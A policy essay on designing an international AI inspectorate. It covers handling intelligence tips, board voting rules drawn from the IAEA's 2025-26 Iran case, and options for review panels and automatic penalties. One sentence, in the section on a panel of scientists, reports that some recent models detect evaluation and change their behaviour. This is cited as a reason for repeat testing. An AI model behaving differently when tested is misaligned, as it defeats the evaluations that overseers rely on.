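An AI inspectorate also needs a rule about rewards for information. The prospect of $20 million gives informants a reason to invent secret sites, and inspectors and interpreters a reason to sell information about real ones. Members should promise not to pay for information about inspections, and should disclose whether they paid for any tip they submit.

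### A procedure for tips about AI

Suppose the United States tells the inspectorate that a Chinese company has installed 30,000 undeclared chips in a disused aluminium smelter, and supplies an invoice for the chips and a satellite picture of new cooling equipment. The inspectorate would follow the same steps if China made a similar accusation about a building in Texas.

When a government sends a tip, such as an invoice, an intake officer from neither camp first makes a permanent record of who sent it, how they obtained it, whether they paid for it and how confident they are in it. If Japan sends the same invoice a week later, the officer asks both governments where they got it. If either refuses to answer, the inspectorate treats the two as one source.

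Next, the staff test whether the material is authentic. They compare the invoice with the seller's genuine paperwork and check the chips' serial numbers against the manufacturer's records. They also buy a picture of the smelter from a different satellite company. Generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, so a document or image that looks right is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2003.

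They then look for independent evidence, preferably something physical. Blix noted that separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. The equivalent evidence for AI is electricity use and heat. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, the smelter would draw about 42 megawatts, nearly all of which would leave the building as heat. Analysts should receive thermal images of the smelter mixed with images of ten ordinary buildings, without being told which building the tip concerns.

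Heat is much less useful if the company hides a training run inside a data centre it has declared for other work, because the building would draw much the same power either way. Inspectors would then need records from monitoring hardware on the chips. Without such hardware, they might have only an informant's claim.

Before reaching any finding, the inspectorate must let China respond, and it should tell China the place, the dates and the suspected activity. The company may be able to prove that the smelter houses an ordinary video service. But an early warning could also help a cheater. Removing 30,000 chips would take days, but an operator could stop a training run and delete the logs in minutes. Inspectors should therefore secure the records in an unannounced visit, if the treaty allows one, and then ask for explanations.

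No finding should rest on information from a single government. The inspectorate would need at least one piece of evidence that its own staff had collected and that pointed to a violation without relying on anything the accuser had sent. In this case, thermal images and sealed records from the smelter might be enough, but the American invoice and picture would not be, however many allies endorsed them.

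The United States should get nothing in return for its tip. It would learn the result only when all members did, and the report would leave out floor plans, security arrangements and details of the company's models. A sudden visit to the smelter would show that inspectors had taken the tip seriously, so they should mix such visits with random ones. Engineers from both camps should examine the inspectors' equipment before and after use, because American agents used UNSCOM's camera system to spy on Iraq.

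Intelligence services will dislike the rule against sending information back to them, because feedback helps them judge their own sources. Some may send fewer tips. But breaking the rule would hurt the inspectorate more, because the states it inspects could then reasonably treat every visit as espionage.

### Sources that the accused cannot see

A government may be willing to name a hidden site but not to explain how it knows, because a copied message could expose the employee who leaked it and a sharp picture could reveal what a satellite can do. The inspectorate would lose some of its best leads if it rejected all such information, but the accused state's engineers would have nothing to check if a finding relied on it.

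The inspectorate's founders could let a three-person panel from neutral countries examine the original material. A partial precedent is the Security Council's independent ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from its Al-Qaida and Islamic State sanctions list. Some governments have agreed to share secret material with that office. The AI panel could report whether the original supported the accusation and whether the supplier had left out anything that favoured the accused. But it could not easily detect a skilful forgery, and the accused state would have to trust panel members it did not know.

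The panel should therefore be able to authorize a visit but never to support a finding. The accused would receive a summary with enough detail to respond, such as the building and the month, but not the informant's name. If a useful summary would identify the informant, the government that supplied the material should decide whether to accept the risk or withdraw it.

Some violators would escape under this rule because the only proof against them would remain secret. A government that was sure of its intelligence could still accuse the suspected state in its own name or impose its own sanctions, but it could not use the inspectorate's reputation to make others believe a claim they could not check.

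### States with weak intelligence services

A system that relies on tips favours countries that can produce them. The United States and China could each regularly send the inspectorate pictures and intercepts about the other's partners. A small state might suspect a neighbour but have no evidence to submit, and if it were accused itself, it might struggle to show that a picture was old or misleading.

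Commercial satellites have narrowed this gap. Doyle reported in The Independent that researchers at King's College London studied Yongbyon with pictures that cost £1,500 each. In 2023, three decades after the Board's closed session, 38 North published *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon*, a public analysis of one of the two sites that North Korea had refused to open. An inspectorate could buy such images for all its members and train their analysts to read them.

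Governments can interfere with the supply of commercial satellite images. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government programme. The inspectorate should therefore buy images from companies in several countries, including China, and keep its own archive. Satellite images also show little of what happens inside an ordinary data centre, so the great powers would keep the advantage they get from informants and intercepted messages.

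A limit on visits prompted by tips would stop the governments that supply the most tips from setting the inspectorate's whole agenda. If the inspectorate made 100 unannounced visits a year, the treaty could reserve 75 for sites chosen at random or under a published plan. Any one government's tips could prompt at most five of the other 25. The inspectorate's head could exceed the limit in an emergency, but would have to tell members how many extra visits took place and why.

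Any member should also be able to ask the inspectorate to investigate a suspicion without supplying intelligence. Staff would begin with public records and commercial images, and would give the request the same priority as one from a great power. The inspectorate could limit each state to two requests a year to discourage frivolous ones. A state inspected because of a false tip should be able to ask for a public statement that inspectors found nothing, since its larger rivals could otherwise keep repeating the accusation.

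## Deciding who turns an inspection report into a verdict

Suppose inspectors follow up the American tip, enter the Chinese smelter and find records of an undeclared training run. Someone must still decide whether China has broken the treaty. At the IAEA, the 35 governments on the Board make that decision, so a state can attack the vote even if it cannot fault the inspectors' measurements.

### Findings from the Secretariat, a verdict from the Board

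IAEA inspectors report in guarded language what they measured, how the state explained it and what they could not confirm. The Secretariat usually describes failures and leaves the formal term "non-compliance" to the Board.

The Statute doesn't define non-compliance, so the Board can treat similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium without declaring it. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. A year later it found Iran in non-compliance. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, while South Korea reported tiny amounts itself and then cooperated. But the Board had no written rule for distinguishing the two cases, and Iran could point out that South Korea was an American ally. An AI treaty should list what counts as a breach, such as an undeclared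 training run above the agreed size or a refusal of access for more than 14 days.

### How governments get a seat and a majority

Each year the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among those ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South-East Asia and the Far East one each. The remaining two seats rotate among African and Asian regions.

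The founders favoured advanced states because the new agency would depend on their uranium, reactors and expertise. Those states were unlikely to hand nuclear material to a body they did not help run. The rule also ensures that some governors understand the reports. But the advanced states return every year, while elected members must step down after two years, so the same governments build up experience of the Board. In 1999 the members approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

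The same rule would give the United States and China permanent seats on an AI inspectorate's board. Most of the other seats for the "most advanced" countries would probably go to American allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. China would therefore have reason to call the board hostile from the start.

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of the governors who vote yes or no, whereas appointing a Director General requires a two-thirds majority. Abstentions don't count, although two-thirds of the Board must be present. If 11 of the 35 governors abstain and two do not vote, 12 of the remaining 22 can make the finding.

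### The June 2025 resolution on Iran

Those were the numbers on 12 June 2025. In November 2024 the Board had asked Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's cooperation by spring 2025. He delivered it on 31 May in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which were part of a secret, structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved them, and the agency does not know where they are now. Inspectors also could not account for some uranium from laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons to produce highly enriched uranium, and it was accumulating it quickly.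 Grossi could therefore give no assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful. But he reported that the agency had no credible indications of a continuing undeclared programme of the earlier kind.

His report was mostly about old activities and Iran's failure to explain them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found its case that Iran had broken its legal obligations compelling, and argued that there was still time to negotiate. Iran sent the agency its objections on 3 June, and the Secretariat circulated them to all members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

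The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 governors voted for it, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and 11 abstained. Most of the votes in favour came from Europe and American allies elsewhere, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. The abstainers included India, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Indonesia and Pakistan. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote.

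In its June resolution, the IAEA Board repeated Grossi's damaging conclusions and found that Iran's failures since 2019 constituted non-compliance, but it left out his statement that he had no credible indications of a continuing programme. The Board supported a diplomatic solution and put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to the German broadcaster DW.

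Israel, which had no seat on the Board, began bombing Iran on 13 June. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Iran stopped cooperating with the agency and accused it of paving the way for the strikes with the May report, according to Iran Daily's *Araghchi* (2025). Iran also complained that the agency had not condemned the strikes. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. A few days later he told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that this came too late, although he had made much the same point in the May report.

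The charge that the agency provided a pretext does little to explain what caused the war. Israel could not have prepared such a large operation overnight, and the United States was already withdrawing staff from the Middle East before the vote, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The Board had set the deadline for Grossi's report the previous November. But the complaint about how his findings were used has some merit, because a government that read only the resolution would have learned all of his findings against Iran and none of what he had said in its favour.

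An AI treaty could require every resolution on a breach to include a one-page summary by the inspectors, covering what they looked for and did not find. This would make the findings harder to exaggerate, though it would not stop an attack.

### From a finding to the Security Council

The Board took another 15 months to refer the case. In June 2026 it adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, which restated the finding and said that the Board was ready to address the referral. The Board referred the case on 9 September. Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades* reported that one government could not vote that day because it was in arrears.

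| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| June 2026, finding restated | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026, referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

If the resolutions had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, all three would have failed, the last by a single vote. Russia and China voted against all three. In September, Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* called the referral largely symbolic, since either country could veto new sanctions.

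The previous referral, in February 2006, led the Security Council to impose sanctions on Iran that December because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, had voted for it. The referral procedure was the same in 2026, but by then both governments had changed their minds.

### What 128 agreements can and cannot prove

In 2026 a team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South examined whether inspection agreements give states enough power to contest findings. The team scored 128 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre on access (the authority to monitor and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance), and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties had stronger inspections and heavier duties than those among many parties,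 which offered more consultation.

The team warned that an "IAEA for AI" could burden developing states without giving them any authority. Its data do not support that claim, because they show which mechanisms an agreement contains but not which countries those mechanisms affect. The team acknowledges this and notes that the NPT looks almost mild when scored this way. The argument about developing states rests instead on the history of the NPT, which is real but concerns only one treaty.

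The link between access and burden is also less surprising than it seems, because the two scales partly measure the same thing. An inspection right creates work for whoever must keep records and let inspectors in. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) studied the same 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. About 50 agreements would therefore score close to zero on both scales, which alone would make the two scores appear to rise together.

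The strongest states also faced many of the strictest inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in the database. Of these, 61 were in agreements between two parties, and in 58 of those the parties inspected each other. Under one such treaty, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). To test the claim about developing states, someone would need to record who was inspected under each agreement, who disputed the results and how often those challenges succeeded.

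The finding about recourse is more useful, and it applies to the IAEA's own rules. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks whether the people affected by a decision have a practical ability to challenge, review and override it. Iran could challenge the May report by circulating a reply and addressing the Board, but nobody outside the Board could review the verdict. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state take disputes, such as one over the meaning of a clause, to independent arbitrators. It excludes disputes about the Board's finding that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has happened, which is the finding that could lead to sanctions.

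### When the accused is a leading power

The IAEA offers almost no precedent for a finding against a great power. Its Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran to the Security Council, but in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, inspectors see only what the government chooses to show them.

The OPCW applies the same rules to every member, but it has struggled when a great power was involved. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights because Syria had used chemical weapons, but Russia prevented stronger action in the Security Council. Three years later the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations.

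Any OPCW member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at very short notice, but none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use such rights when a great power backs the suspect, because no state wants to make the accusation. Accusing a great power itself would be even harder.

Courts have had similar trouble getting countries to accept their rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to take part or accept the result. Neither country could stop the judges from publishing their reasons, and other governments still cite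 both rulings. An inspectorate's verdict against either country would probably meet the same response.

### Five designs

The founders can split the process between report and verdict into separate decisions and choose who controls each one. They have at least five tools for this, and they can combine them.

| Design | If inspectors report the United States or China | Can either one block it? |
|---|---|---|
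| Publication before any vote | Every government sees the evidence | Not once inspectors have collected it |
| Standing panel of scientists | The accused gets a ruling by a deadline | Not by vote, but it could obstruct appointments |
| Equal votes for rival groups | Depends on whether each group must agree | Yes, with a few partners, if each must agree |
| Seats for states without leading AI firms | Those states hold the deciding votes | Only by persuading enough of them |
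| Automatic consequences for refusal | A refusal triggers a listed penalty without a vote | No, but it could defy the penalty or leave |

#### Publishing first

The IAEA's reports on Iran are confidential until the Board votes to release them, as it did in June 2025. In practice they leak, often within hours, so journalists describe the contents before most people can check them. An AI inspectorate could instead publish its reports without a vote, so that governments couldn't vote to block them. The accused state would receive a draft and have 30 days to reply, and on the 31st day the inspectorate would publish the report with the reply attached.

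The OPCW has given its staff some of the power to reach a verdict. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that identified users of chemical weapons in Syria, and in June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff identify them. Two years later the staff published their first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

A published report can matter even when no punishment follows. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that calling North Korea's bomb a failure of the NPT overlooks the treaty's function of detecting what a state is doing. North Korea built its weapons, but other governments had known since the early 1990s that its declarations were false.

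The United States or China could still prevent a damaging report by refusing inspectors entry. Either could also claim that most of the evidence was a trade or military secret, so a neutral official should decide what to delete from the report.

#### A panel to hear challenges

A standing panel of scientists would give an accused state the independent review that the IAEA lacks. It would check whether inspectors had followed their published method, whether the measurements supported their conclusion, and whether the state's explanation fitted the measurements equally well. It would not decide how to punish the state.

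Such a panel would have plenty of work in AI, because test results depend on the testers and, as Rost points out, some recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. The panel could order a second team to repeat the test without seeing the first team's results. For hardware, it could order a second examination of the seals and sensor readings.

A panel could have nine scientists, with three from the American group, three from the Chinese group and three from neither. The inspectors' finding would stand unless five of the nine voted to overturn it within 60 days, so either group's three nominees would need two more votes to overturn it. If upholding a finding required a unanimous vote, one scientist loyal to either side could block it.

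A state that cannot win a vote may stop the panel from meeting. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so an adverse ruling is almost impossible to vote down. But the United States began blocking appointments to the appeals body in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. An AI treaty should keep panel members in office until their successors arrive, so that a state cannot shut down the panel by blocking appointments.

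The scientists could come from existing networks. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). But summarizing research is different from judging whether China has lied about a data centre, and panel members would need protection from their own governments.

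#### Equal votes for rival groups

Requiring a majority in each camp makes sense for electing a head, because both sides have to work with the winner, but it is a poor rule for findings. On the 35-member board in the earlier example, China would need only three partners to block a finding against itself, and the United States five. Both would be nearly immune to adverse findings, a protection most other states would not have.

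The founders could instead give the two groups equal numbers of seats and count all the votes together. If each group votes as a bloc and all 35 members vote, a finding needs 18 votes:

| Board | Unaligned votes needed to find against China | Unaligned votes needed to find against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 12 American-aligned, 8 Chinese-aligned, 15 unaligned | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| 10 American-aligned, 10 Chinese-aligned, 15 unaligned | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

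Abstentions would matter even more. Under the IAEA's rule, if all 15 unaligned members of the unequal board abstained, the Americans and their partners could find China in breach by 12 votes to 8. The treaty should therefore require 18 yes votes however many members abstain. All three resolutions on Iran would still have passed under that requirement.

Equal groups would be hard to negotiate. American allies outnumber China's close partners among the countries with advanced AI, so some allies would have to give up seats they could win under the IAEA's formula. In return, they would get a board whose findings China could not attribute to a built-in American majority.

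#### Seats for states without leading AI firms

The equal-groups design relies on the 15 unaligned members, so it matters who they are. The treaty could reserve these seats for states that have no company on the inspectorate's list of leading developers and host less than, say, 1% of the world's large AI clusters. Regions would elect the members for staggered terms. Developing states would then share the authority to judge as well as the burden of compliance, as the hackathon team wanted.

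They might not want to use it. India, Brazil and South Africa all abstained on Iran in June 2025, and they would have stronger reasons to abstain in a case against their largest trading partner. A finding would need 18 yes votes, so China could defeat one backed by the United States by persuading 8 of the 15 to abstain, and the United States could do the same in a case against it. Either could offer loans or chips, or threaten to withhold them. A secret ballot would make it difficult to check whether a government had voted as promised, but it would also hide each government's reasons from its own citizens. For a technical question, a secret ballot seems better, provided the evidence is already public.

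Small states would also need help to understand the evidence. The inspectorate could pay for one independent technical adviser per reserved seat. At €150,000 each, 15 advisers would cost €2.25 million a year. Without them, many governors would have to rely on briefings from American or Chinese diplomats.

#### Automatic consequences

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings from computing equipment to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The treaty could also make the response to refusals automatic. If a state kept inspectors out for 14 days, the inspectorate would publicly list the site as "not verified", and penalties set out in the treaty would follow without a vote.

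The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar mechanism called snapback. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to block them. Russia and China still deny that the sanctions returned in 2025, so even an automatic penalty depends on governments to carry it out.

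Few countries would stop selling chips to the United States or China, or cut off trade with them, over a refused visit. Reciprocity is more credible because it needs only the other power to act. If the United States kept inspectors out of a data centre in Texas for 60 days, China could close sites with the same amount of computing to inspectors until the United States relented. Neither country could veto this, and each would know that refusing inspectors meant losing inspections of its rival's sites. But if each refusal led to another, one dispute could end inspections altogether. The treaty could cap these closures at 10% of each country's declared computing and leave anything further to negotiation.

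An automatic rule needs some exceptions. Without them, it would have penalized Iran for keeping inspectors away from buildings that other states had just bombed. The panel of scientists could suspend the deadline after an attack, a fire or another real danger, but only for a fixed period and at named sites.

### How much of a veto to leave

If the founders give neither leading power a veto over anything, neither may join. Wan and colleagues describe how states negotiated the treaty banning cluster munitions after a forum that required consensus repeatedly deadlocked. The new negotiations allowed voting, so no single state could block them. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China. A weapons ban can still stigmatize states that stay outside it, but an AI inspectorate needs both leading powers as members.

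If the United States and China won't join without a veto, it should cover only sanctions. Each could block joint penalties against itself, but could not stop inspectors from publishing or the panel from ruling. China could then prevent an embargo over the smelter, but its engineers and those of every other member could still read what the inspectors found there.
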